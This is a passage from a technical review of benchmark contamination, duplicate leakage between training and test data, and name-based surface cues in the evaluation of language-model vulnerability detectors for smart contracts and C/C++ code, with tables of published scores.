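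The organisers scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training file above a random unseen file. Guessing gives 0.5. On the model StarCoder2-3B, average loss scored 0.594 and Min-K% scored 0.597. The winning method, SERSEM, scored 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on a model the organisers had held back, so it would still rank an unseen file above a training file almost a quarter of the time. SERSEM gives extra weight to comments and long names, and also uses the model's internal activations.

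SERSEM requires the model's weights, which OpenAI does not release for GPT-4o. Even a perfect method of this kind would show only that a contract was in the training data, not that the model used the label to answer.

### Canary strings and the end of SWE-bench Verified

A canary string is a unique piece of random text that the makers of a benchmark put in every file. Model developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, at least one of the files probably remained in its training data. The method fails when someone copies the test items without the string, and it can't protect files that were circulating before the makers added it.

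The odd comment format in SmartBugs Curated could serve as an accidental canary. If a model adds `<yes> <report>` when completing an unannotated contract, its training data almost certainly included the annotated files or text that quotes them. This would show that the model had seen the format, but not that it remembered any particular label.

SWE-bench Verified is an example of a contaminated benchmark. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on it. The company had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. For example, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix with the right line number when given a task's ID. OpenAI published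 examples but not how often this happened, so the extent of the memorisation is unclear.

A model can also benefit from write-ups without having memorised the fix. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a detail from the release notes, that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI dropped the benchmark because of faulty tasks as well as contamination. It had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found less contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

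SmartBugs Curated has been public for longer than SWE-bench, so recent models could plausibly reproduce some of its labels from memory. However, the results on SWE-bench do not show that GPT-4o did so in 2024 or 2025.

### 100 public bugs and 35 private ones

Testers can avoid exposed labels by using code that has never been public. In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues compared five models on public and private Java code. The public set, CWE-Bench-Java, contains 120 open-source projects with one known vulnerability each, and 100 of them were usable. The private set contains 35 vulnerabilities from Teamscale, a commercial program with 1.7 million lines of code. Its maker, CQSE, employs two of the researchers.

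For each vulnerability, Dozono and colleagues gave the model all the files that developers later changed to fix it. They asked the model to list the vulnerable methods (Java's term for functions). The model scored a hit if it named at least one method that the developers had changed. Each reported vulnerability that included none of these methods counted as a false alarm.

| Model | Public: precision | Public: recall | Public: F1 | Private: precision | Private: recall | Private: F1 |
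|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| o3-mini | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| **Mean** | **0.56** | **0.67** | **0.59** | **0.34** | **0.45** | **0.37** |

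Every model did worse on the private code by all three measures. Mean precision fell from 56% to 34%, and mean F1 fell by about 20 points. The drop in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Dozono and colleagues consider this strong evidence that contamination inflates scores on public code. Their result is consistent with contamination, but it could also have other causes. All 35 private vulnerabilities come from one program, whose code may simply be hard to analyse. The public vulnerabilities come from 100 projects, so one unusual project would hardly affect the average.

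The two sets also contain different kinds of bugs. Dozono and colleagues sorted them into two broad groups, access control and injection, because the private set had too few examples of the specific types found in the public set. All 46 public bugs in the access control group are path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. The 25 private bugs in that group could include other failures to restrict access, which may be harder to recognise from a few files.

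GPT-4o's results suggest that the type of bug matters. Between the public and private bugs, its F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.45 on access control but rose from 0.63 to 0.67 on injection, where an attacker gets the program to treat input as code or commands. Exposed labels should have helped with both types of public bug. However, there were only ten private injection bugs, and the other four models did worse on them than on the public ones.

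The different proportions of the two groups do not explain the drop. If the public set had the same proportions as the private one, mean recall on it would be about 70% instead of 67%, and the gap would be slightly larger.

Even if exposure to public code caused the whole drop, memorised labels need not be the reason. A model that has read a lot of code from a public project, or from others that use the same libraries, may understand that project's code better without knowing any of its bugs. Dozono and colleagues cite an earlier study of code completion and summarisation in which models did significantly worse on private code than on public code in C++, but not in C#.

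### Bugs from before and after a date

Dozono and colleagues also used entries in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws, to split the public vulnerabilities by date into 81 from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 or later. The p-values in the table give the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the date had no effect.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Recall before 2023 | Recall from 2023 | p | F1 before 2023 | F1 from 2023 | p |
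|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

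Only GPT-4o and o3-mini had significant drops. GPT-4o's drop was in recall, with its drop in F1 narrowly missing significance at the 0.05 level, and o3-mini's was in both recall and F1. These two models have the earliest cutoff, so this is the pattern one would expect if exposure mattered. But they come from the same company, and a difference of a few bugs out of 19 would change the result.

The date split is also a poor test of unseen code. Of the 19 later vulnerabilities, 18 have CVE entries from 2023 and only one has an entry from 2024. Many of the 2023 entries may have appeared before October 2023, the earliest training cutoff among the models. For the two Claude models, nearly all 19 could have been in the training data. The split therefore mostly compares older bugs with newer ones. People have had more time to write about the older bugs, but those bugs may also be easier.

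Vulnerable code is also usually older than its CVE entry, and Dozono and colleagues could not tell when developers had introduced each bug. A model may therefore have seen the code before its training cutoff, even if the explanation of the bug came later. This matters less when testing whether a model has memorised labels than when testing whether it has seen the code.

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) tested eight language models on 200 Java methods each and compared each model's F1 on all the methods with its F1 on those whose CVE entry appeared after that model's training cutoff. If memorised answers raised scores, F1 should be lower on the later methods. It was higher for six models, unchanged for one and lower for one, DeepSeek-v3, which scored 0.302 on all the methods and 0.286 on the later ones. GPT-4o scored 0.488 on all the methods and 0.528 on the later ones, and Claude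 Sonnet 4 scored 0.444 and 0.480.

This is limited evidence against a large effect. The full sample includes the later methods, so the comparison understates any difference between older and newer bugs. Only about 12% of the full test set dates from before GPT-4o's cutoff. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older bugs may be harder, which could hide a benefit from memorisation.

Tests on smart contract cases from after a model's training cutoff are often very small. *EvoPoC* (2026) reports that its system, which writes working attacks on vulnerable contracts, succeeded on all four cases that became public after its model's cutoff. That rules out recall of those four attacks, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 40% to 100%. Without the system's added knowledge base, the model succeeded on none of the 88 cases in the full test, so it was not simply reproducing published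 attacks from memory.

### Separating memorisation from the type of code

SmartBugs Curated differs from the deployed contracts in both the type of code and whether the labels were public. Testing all four combinations of these factors could separate their effects. The table arranges Salzano and colleagues' four F1 scores for GPT-4o by type of code and whether the labels were public.

| | Textbook contracts | Deployed contracts |
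|---|---|---|
| **Labels public before the cutoff** | SmartBugs Curated: 31.8% | No score |
| **Labels not public before the cutoff** | 50 newer contracts: 70.8% | 400 older contracts: 1.9%; 50 newer contracts: 7.7% |

The 400 older contracts go in the bottom row because their hand-made labels were published after the cutoff. This leaves the top right cell empty, so the data cannot show whether exposed labels would help on deployed code.

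The difference within the textbook column isolates memorisation, provided that the contracts are otherwise alike. The difference within the bottom row shows how much of the gap remains without exposed labels. Together they make up the measured gap:

Measured gap = (exposed textbook − unexposed textbook) + (unexposed textbook − unexposed deployed)

With the 50 newer deployed contracts in the last position, this gives (31.8 − 70.8) + (70.8 − 7.7) = −39.0 + 63.1 = 24.1 points. GPT-4o scored higher on the textbook contracts whose labels were supposedly new, and the gap between textbook and deployed code was wider without exposed labels than with them. If memorised labels had produced the gap, the first term would be positive and the second would be much smaller than the total.

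The scores are not directly comparable, because the 31.8% is an average over nine categories and the 70.8% appears to come from pooled counts. But pooling hardly changes the SmartBugs Curated score. With 92 hits, 365 reports and 206 labelled lines, the pooled F1 is about 2 × 92 / (365 + 206), or 32%. Any false reports of front running would lower this slightly, but they can't be counted from the published percentages.

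The choice of contracts is a bigger problem. If the newer textbook contracts are much easier than those in SmartBugs Curated, or are old examples republished in new articles, the difference of −39 points is weak evidence for or against memorisation. The 7.7% is also based on very few labelled bugs.

Salzano and colleagues suggest that data leakage plays a key role in GPT-4o's results. Their scores do not support a key role for leakage in the gap as a whole, although memorisation may have raised the score on SmartBugs Curated by an unknown amount.

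### What a clean test would need

A better version of this test would fill all four cells with contracts of similar length and similar kinds of bugs, and score them all the same way. The empty cell could hold contracts that attackers robbed before the cutoff, in attacks that have been explained publicly. Testers would need to date each contract by when an explanation of its bug first became public, not by when someone added the contract to a dataset. They would also need to search for older copies of the same code.

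The sets would have to be much larger than 50 contracts. If recall is around 50%, a test needs about 390 bugs in each cell to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at a 5% significance level. A 40-point difference takes about 25 bugs per cell, so small sets can reveal only very large effects.

New labels also have to stay private. Dozono and colleagues did not publish their private dataset, though they offer it to individual research groups. They still had to send the code to the companies that run the models, but sent it only to those under contract with CQSE.

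Random assignment would remove the need to match contracts. Researchers could write several hundred new contracts, add comments that name the bugs to a random half, and train an open model further on that half. They would then test the model on both halves with the comments deleted. Since only chance decides which contracts the model has seen, a higher score on the training half would measure the benefit of exposure. A second copy of the model, trained on the same half without the comments, would show how much of that benefit comes from the labels and how much from familiar code.

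## Duplicates and leaked test data in detectors trained on labelled code

The tests on SmartBugs Curated used GPT-4 and GPT-4o without further training for the task. Many other detectors are fine-tuned, meaning researchers train an existing model further on code labelled as vulnerable or clean. They usually hold back part of the same dataset for testing. If that part contains copies of training items, the model can get those right from memory.

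Overlap between fine-tuning and test data can't explain GPT-4o's drop on deployed contracts, because Salzano and colleagues did no fine-tuning. It matters for the scores above 90% that some papers report for fine-tuned detectors. It is easier to check than exposure during pretraining, because the researchers have the fine-tuning data.

### How a random split leaks answers

A random split assigns each contract in a dataset to training or testing by chance, often with 80% going to training. At that ratio, if two token contracts differ only in the token's name and one lands in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set. If a test contract has two copies elsewhere in the dataset, the chance that the model trained on at least one is 1 − 0.2² = 96%.

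In the following example, 30 of 100 test items have a copy in the training data, and the detector gets all 30 right. Half of those 30 items are vulnerable, as are half of the other 70.

| | 30 copies | 70 new items | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable items found | 15 of 15 | 21 of 35 | 36 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Precision | 100% | 60% | 72% |
| Recall | 100% | 60% | 72% |
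| F1 | 100% | 60% | 72% |

The paper would report an F1 of 72%, but a user with new code should expect 60%.

Copies inflate accuracy by d × (1 − s), where d is the share of test items that are copies and s is the accuracy on new items. With 30% copies, a detector that performs at chance would rise from 50% to 65%, while one with 90% accuracy would rise to 93%. Copies therefore narrow the measured gap between weak and strong detectors, as long as both have memorized the copies equally well.

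### How much Solidity code is copied

Copying is unusually common on Ethereum. *Characterizing Code Clones in the Ethereum Smart Contract Ecosystem* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports duplicates for over 96% of 10 million contracts. *When Deep Learning Meets Smart Contracts* (2020) gives a clone ratio of around 90% for more than 22,000 contracts.

Some of this duplication comes from developers who deploy their own code repeatedly, but *Checking Smart Contracts with Structural Code Embedding* (2020) reports a clone ratio of 51% even after excluding copies by the same creator. Shared templates are one reason. Of the 22,725 contracts it analysed, 68.3% contained code for ERC20, the standard interface for tokens.

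Newer contracts are also often duplicated. In *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions*, Sannini, Salzano and colleagues (2026) collected 203,033 source files of contracts still in use in 2024 or later. Removing files that were identical apart from spacing left 82,337, so 59% were redundant. The rate depends on the unit of comparison, and the paper cites earlier estimates of 79.2% for whole contracts and 30.1% for single functions.

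Developers who want their own code checked before deployment need to know how a detector performs on code that is at least partly new. There is an argument for keeping copies in the test set, since Ethereum contains them too, and recognising a copy of a known buggy contract is useful. *When Deep Learning Meets Smart Contracts* describes a search that started from 52 such contracts and found more than 1,000 related bugs. But a plain search for similar code can find these copies without a model that understands vulnerabilities.

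### Overlap between public bug collections

Testing on a separate dataset doesn't always solve the problem, because the well-known collections contain entries taken from one another. Di Angelo and Salzer compared 13 of them, matching contracts by address or by code with comments and spacing removed. SmartBugs Curated had 129 labels left after they cleaned it, and the table shows how many of these also appear in other collections.

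| Other collection | Labels shared with SmartBugs Curated | Share of the 129 |
|---|---|---|
| SWC registry, a catalogue of weaknesses with code samples | 31 | 24% |
| ContractFuzzer | 10 | 8% |
| Not So Smart Contracts, a teaching collection | 7 | 5% |
| Doublade | 7 | 5% |
| Zeus | 1 | 1% |

Between 31 and 56 of the 129 labels have a match in at least one of these collections. The count is a range because a label may appear in several of them. The true overlap in code is probably larger, because this kind of matching misses contracts with renamed variables. SmartBugs credits the source of some borrowed contracts. For example, the header of its sample contract `timed_crowdsale.sol` lists the SWC registry as the source.

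A detector trained on the SWC registry and tested on SmartBugs Curated would therefore have about a quarter of the test contracts and their labels in its training data. Merging the two collections and splitting them at random would also leak test data into the training set, unless someone removed the shared contracts first. *Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection in Low-Resource Smart Contracts Through Solidity-Only Training* (2026) takes its labelled Solidity data from both collections and other sources. Its main test is less exposed to this leakage because it uses contracts written in Vyper, a different language.

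Individual collections also contain duplicates. Di Angelo and Salzer set aside 3,009 of the 10,533 labels in the Zeus dataset because they repeated others.

### Scores before and after removing duplicates

In *Vulnerability-Hunter*, Yizhou Chen (2024) measured how duplicates affect Solidity detectors. The dataset, ESC, has 40,932 Ethereum contracts, many of them duplicates. Chen trained the detectors on a random 80% of the contracts and tested them on the other 20%, then repeated the experiment after removing duplicates. The table gives F1 in percent. AFPNet is Chen's own detector.

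| Detector | Reentrancy: with duplicates | Reentrancy: without | Timestamp dependence: with duplicates | Timestamp dependence: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFPNet | 95.2 | 88.1 | 92.3 | 85.7 |
| AME | 87.9 | 80.0 | 84.1 | 77.9 |
| CGE | 86.4 | 80.3 | 87.8 | 78.8 |
| LineVul | 83.1 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| TMP | 78.1 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 77.3 |

Nine of the ten scores fell, and the average drop was about five points. Part of the drop may come from the smaller training set, since removing duplicates also removes training examples.

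Removing duplicates changed the ranking more than the average score. The spread among the four older detectors on reentrancy shrank from almost ten points to 1.4, and their scores also converged on timestamp dependence. Much of the apparent progress from TMP to AME and CGE may have come from better memorization of copied contracts. AFPNet kept a lead of about seven points on both bugs.

### PrimeVul and the fall from 68% to 3%

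A much larger drop appears in C and C++ code. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined several datasets of vulnerable functions from open-source projects, then built PrimeVul as a cleaner alternative.

In the widely used BigVul dataset, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test set were exact copies of training items, and in CVEfixes the figure was 18.9%. DiverseVul had been deduplicated, but 3.3% remained because the process treated functions that differed only in spacing as different.

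Many labels were also wrong. These datasets label every function that developers changed in a security fix as vulnerable, although developers often change other code at the same time. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier manual check in which only 25% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels were correct. A model can still score well on BigVul by learning which functions tend to change in a security fix, because the test labels have the same kind of error as the training labels.

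Random splits also ignore time. A model may train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version. Or a developer may repair the same mistake in five functions at once, and the split may put four in training and one in testing.

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul as follows:

1. They merged BigVul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul, removed all spacing from the functions, and kept one copy of each distinct text.
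2. They labelled a function as vulnerable if it was the only one that a security fix had changed. They also accepted it if the official description of the vulnerability named the function, or named its file and the fix had changed nothing else there. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were correct.
3. They sorted the functions by the date of the fix. The oldest 80% went into training, the next 10% into validation and the newest 10% into the test set. Functions from the same fix stayed together.

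PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 clean functions from 755 projects. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on BigVul and on PrimeVul. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Model | Parameters | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 60 million | 64.9 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
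| UniXcoder | 125 million | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 7 billion | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 7 billion | 67.3 | 1.9 | 19.6 |

The counts behind StarCoder2's 3.1% can be calculated from its published F1 and accuracy. The PrimeVul test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 clean functions. After training on BigVul, the model found about 12 of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 71 clean ones. After training on PrimeVul, it found about 85 and wrongly flagged about 162. The same calculation for BigVul's test set shows that the model found at least half of the functions labelled vulnerable. The drop is therefore mainly a loss of recall, which the lower share of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul can't explain.

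Exact copies explain only a small part of StarCoder2's drop in F1 from BigVul to PrimeVul. Even if the model got every copied vulnerable function in BigVul right, leaving those functions out would lower its F1 from 68% to between 62% and 66%, depending on its precision and recall. Near-copies could add to this, but Ding and colleagues did not count them. The two datasets also differ in their labels, date split and mix of projects, and no experiment in the paper separates these effects from that of duplicates. Training on PrimeVul instead of BigVul recovered 15 points, which suggests that training on wrong labels caused some of the drop.

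PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, which share at least 80% of their text. The fine-tuned StarCoder2 judged both versions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and called both clean in 88.3%. GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting judged both correctly in 12.9% of pairs, below the 22.7% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 was not fine-tuned, so its low score shows that the pairs are hard even for a model whose training data did not change.

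### Later scores on PrimeVul

Newer models may do much better. The online leaderboard Wizwand lists a best F1 of 68.74% on its *PrimeVul* page and 67.93% for the open model Qwen2.5-32B on its *vulnerability detection* page.

These figures mean little without the test settings. An F1 of 68% would be a large improvement over StarCoder2 on the full test set, where flagging every function as vulnerable gives 5.2%. On the pairs alone, half of the functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function gives 66.7%.

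The leaderboard also lists a best score of 93.66 for pairs judged correctly. A model can't reach that score by flagging everything, so it is a better sign of progress if the test was comparable to the 2024 one. PrimeVul has been public since 2024, so recent models may have seen its labels in pretraining.

### Trained on contracts from 2017, tested on contracts from 2022

The survey *Direction for Detection* (2024) reports that models for C and C++ score lower when the test items are newer than the training items. Balci, Aydede and colleagues provide a similar test for Ethereum in *Examining the Effectiveness of Transformer-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Scan* (2026). They trained two small neural networks on bytecode to recognise "greedy" contracts, which accept ether but can never pay it out. One was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was an LSTM,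 an older design for sequences.

The older dataset covers contracts deployed up to the end of 2017, and the newer one covers January to April 2022. The J values and the last column of the table were calculated from the published figures.

| Trained on | Tested on | Transformer F1 | Transformer J | LSTM F1 | LSTM J | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
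| 2017 | 2022 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 2022 | 2022 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 2022 | 2017 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

An F1 of 0.55 on the 2022 contracts is almost exactly what a program would get by flagging everything. The transformer kept some ability to tell the two classes apart, as measured by Youden's J, and the LSTM kept very little.

Balci and colleagues removed duplicates from both datasets, so exact copies did not produce the high scores within each period, though near-copies could have contributed. The vulnerable contracts in the newer set are also longer, averaging about 6,000 instructions against about 1,500 in the older set. All of the newer contracts have published source code, and their labels went through an extra check that removed false alarms. The experiment shows that a high score on a random split can vanish on contracts from another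 period, but because of these differences it does not show how much of the drop is due to the date alone.

### How detectors from 2025 and 2026 split their data

Some recent work takes care to prevent leaks. *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (2026) describes a system that explains vulnerabilities and rates their severity. It keeps all samples from one project in the same set, because having code from the same project in both training and testing would inflate the results. The split has 710 training, 145 validation and 144 test samples.

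*MOS* (2025), a paper on a fine-tuned detector, notes that datasets such as one by Qian and colleagues often contain many duplicates and similar code patterns. Its test data combines that dataset with SmartBugs Curated to make the evaluation more representative. This lowers the share of duplicates but does not remove them.

Other papers still risk having duplicates in both the training and test data. *Bridging Source Code and Bytecode for Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2025) collects contracts using Qian and colleagues' methods and splits them at random in a 7:1:2 ratio. The three cleaning steps it lists remove incomplete, trivial and mismatched contracts, but not duplicates.

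*Solidity Meets LLMs* (Ghorab, Mokhati and Ghorab, 2026) reports an F1 of 92% for BERT, a language model from 2018, fine-tuned on code fragments. The data was split into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and the paper describes no step for removing duplicates. The vulnerable fragment in its example is five lines long, and otherwise different contracts can easily share five lines.

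Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) may have tested their models on some of the contracts used to train them. In *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner*, they fine-tuned five models on 28 contracts from a collection of 108, then evaluated them on a random 80% of the same collection, or about 86 contracts. If both figures are right, the two sets share at least six contracts, because 28 and 86 add up to 114, six more than the collection holds.

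These examples show that both practices exist, but not how common each is. Splitting by project is a weaker safeguard in Solidity than in most languages, because so much code is copied between different creators. Researchers would need to remove near-copies across the whole dataset before splitting it by project or date.

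## Function names and other surface cues

Textbook contracts often have names that reveal the bug, so a model could score well on them without analysing the code, even if it had never seen their labels. Such a name is a surface cue, meaning a name, comment or keyword that correlates with a label but doesn't make the code vulnerable.

Salzano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may react to a function signature it associates with a bug rather than to what the function does. A signature is the line that gives a function's name and parameters. They point to false alarms in which GPT-4o reported reentrancy or an unchecked call on lines that merely contained the word "call", for example in a signature. GPT-4o also raised false alarms on `transfer()`, which is designed to prevent reentrancy by leaving the recipient too little computation to call back.

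Salzano and colleagues don't report how many false alarms were of this kind. They suspect that GPT-4o learned the association because reentrancy is the most common bug in SmartBugs Curated. Unchecked calls are more common there, but that bug also involves calls, so the association remains plausible.

Deleting a contract's comments does not remove the cues in its names. The SmartBugs contract with the overflow bug is still called `Overflow_Add`, and its only function is still called `add`.

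### Four versions of one contract

Renaming can show whether a detector relies on such cues. Take the `withdraw` function with the reentrancy bug and its repaired version, which clears the balance before it pays. Put each in a contract called `ReentrancyBank`, then make a copy of each with neutral names. The vulnerable function now looks like this:

```solidity
function f1() public {
    uint v1 = m1[msg.sender];
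    require(v1 > 0);
    (bool v2, ) = msg.sender.call{value: v1}("");
    require(v2);
    m1[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

The bug is still there, and so is the word `call`, which can't be renamed because it is part of the language. The table shows which of the four versions each detector would report as vulnerable to reentrancy.

| Code | Names | Follows names | Follows the word `call` | Checks the order of statements | Checks the order only if a name suggests it |
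|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Telling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repaired | Telling | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vulnerable | Neutral | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repaired | Neutral | No | Yes | No | No |

All four detectors get full marks on a test that uses only vulnerable contracts whose names hint at the bug, so that test can't distinguish them. Adding the repaired version shows which two rely on the names even when the bug is gone. The detector in the last column passes that test too and fails only when the names are neutral, because it can reason about reentrancy but needs a hint to start.

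A test is weaker when its clean examples have little in common with its vulnerable ones. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models scored higher on unpaired data than on vulnerable functions paired with their patched versions. On the unpaired data, the models may have relied on superficial patterns that distinguish unrelated functions.

### Fifteen models on 88 pairs of contracts

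*Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) reports this kind of experiment on 88 pairs of contracts. In each pair, one contract has a defect and the other is nearly identical but lacks it. The pairs cover 49 types of defect, including reentrancy, wasteful loops and outdated compiler versions.

In the original collection, the file or the vulnerable function is named after the defect. Susan and colleagues made a second version in which they renamed contracts, functions, parameters and variables. They also mention comments in their research question, but the only changes they describe are to names.

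Each model was told to act as a senior auditor and conduct a "deep-dive security analysis", but was not given a list of bug types. Reporting the known defect counted as a hit on the vulnerable contract and as a false alarm on its repaired version. Reports of other defects did not count, so the false-positive rates below understate how many false alarms a user would see.

The 15 models all cost less than $5 per million tokens, a limit that excluded flagships such as Claude Opus 4.5. Three also ran as compressed copies on a local computer, making 18 runs in total. The table shows the published percentages for one run of each model, along with averages over all 18 runs calculated from the published counts.

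| Model | Recall, telling names | Recall, neutral names | False-positive rate, telling names | False-positive rate, neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 69 | 38 | 38 | 35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 68 | 43 | 23 | 27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 67 | 43 | 30 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 64 | 37 | 21 | 21 |
| Qwen3 235B, instruct | 62 | 39 | 37 | 34 |
| Qwen3 30B, instruct | 60 | 28 | 51 | 29 |
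| Devstral | 57 | 38 | 40 | 29 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 55 | 31 | 17 | 22 |
| Devstral Small | 55 | 32 | 38 | 22 |
| Magistral Medium | 52 | 28 | 28 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 46 | 22 | 21 | 19 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 43 | 19 | 14 | 10 |
| Magistral 24B | 40 | 23 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 35 | 26 | 35 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| **Average of 18 runs** | **52** | **31** | **29** | **23** |

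With neutral names, recall fell in every run, and the models could barely tell the vulnerable contracts from the repaired ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, fell from 0.62 to 0.54, and no model scored above 0.58. Guessing would score 0.5.

Susan and colleagues attribute the drop to lexical bias, meaning that the models detect defects from wording rather than by reasoning about the code. But models simply reporting the defects that names mention explains only a small part of the drop. A model that did this would report the same defect in both contracts of a pair, so renaming would lower recall and the false-positive rate equally. Instead, renaming lowered recall by 21 points and the false-positive rate by only 6.

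The other 15 points fit the explanation that the model can detect the defects but needs a hint. The 49 types of defect include dead code and text in single quotes, which a model may leave out of a security analysis. If a name mentions the defect, the model can infer which defect is being tested and check whether it is present. Some names in the repaired contracts may also reveal that the defect is absent, which would let a model tell the repaired contract from the defective one without reading the code.

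Memorisation could also have contributed. Arusoaie and Susan published the original collection in 2024, so newer models may have seen it in training. Renaming makes the contracts look less like the published ones, which could stop a model from recalling their labels. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the names themselves.

The scoring may have exaggerated the drop. A program matched each model's report to a defect type by similarity of meaning, and it agreed with manual classification 92% of the time. A model that sees "reentrancy" in a name is likely to repeat the word, which makes its report easier to match. If the program missed more correct reports on the renamed contracts, the true drop is smaller than measured. Susan and colleagues argue that the true drop is probably larger, because the program's errors are mostly missed correct detections. Separate accuracy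 figures for the two sets of names would resolve the disagreement.

### Step-by-step prompts and tool reports

Susan and colleagues also tried to improve the results on the renamed contracts. They used a longer prompt that asked for step-by-step analysis, and gave the models a report from the rule-based tool Slither. These are averages over the 18 runs, again calculated from the published counts:

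| Prompt | Slither report | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 31% | 23% | 0.54 |
| Step-by-step | No | 23% | 16% | 0.53 |
| Plain | Yes | 38% | 24% | 0.57 |
| Step-by-step | Yes | 29% | 14% | 0.58 |

The step-by-step prompt made the models report less but did not make them better at telling the contracts apart. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the prompt also told the models to report only realistically exploitable risks. A model that follows this instruction will leave out dead code and wasteful loops, and the test counts those omissions as misses. Formatting problems also affected the result, as GPT-OSS 120B gave an unusable answer for 136 of the 176 contracts and its recall fell to 7%.

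Slither's report can point a model to a type of bug, as a telling function name can, and it helped somewhat. Qwen3 30B in thinking mode gained the most hits, going from 17 to 30, while its false alarms rose only from 9 to 10. Susan and colleagues warn that the models often adopted the tool's findings with little scrutiny. The number of Qwen3 30B's reports that matched Slither's rose by 354%.

### Neutral and misleading names in other code tasks

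Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested how names affect other programming tasks with a framework called Face/Off. It renames a function's own identifiers (its name, parameters and variables) without changing what the code does. Besides the original names, there are three conditions:

- Similar names replace each identifier with one of related meaning.
- Neutral names are placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`.
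- Misleading names come from an unrelated function.

In the matching task, the model decides whether a description fits a function. In the choice task, it picks between the correct description and the description of the function that supplied the misleading names. In the completion task, it finishes a partly written function without seeing a description. None of these tasks involves finding vulnerabilities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

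| Task | Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Matching | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Matching | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Choice | GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |
| Choice | Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| Choice | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| Completion | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
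| Completion | Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| Completion | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |

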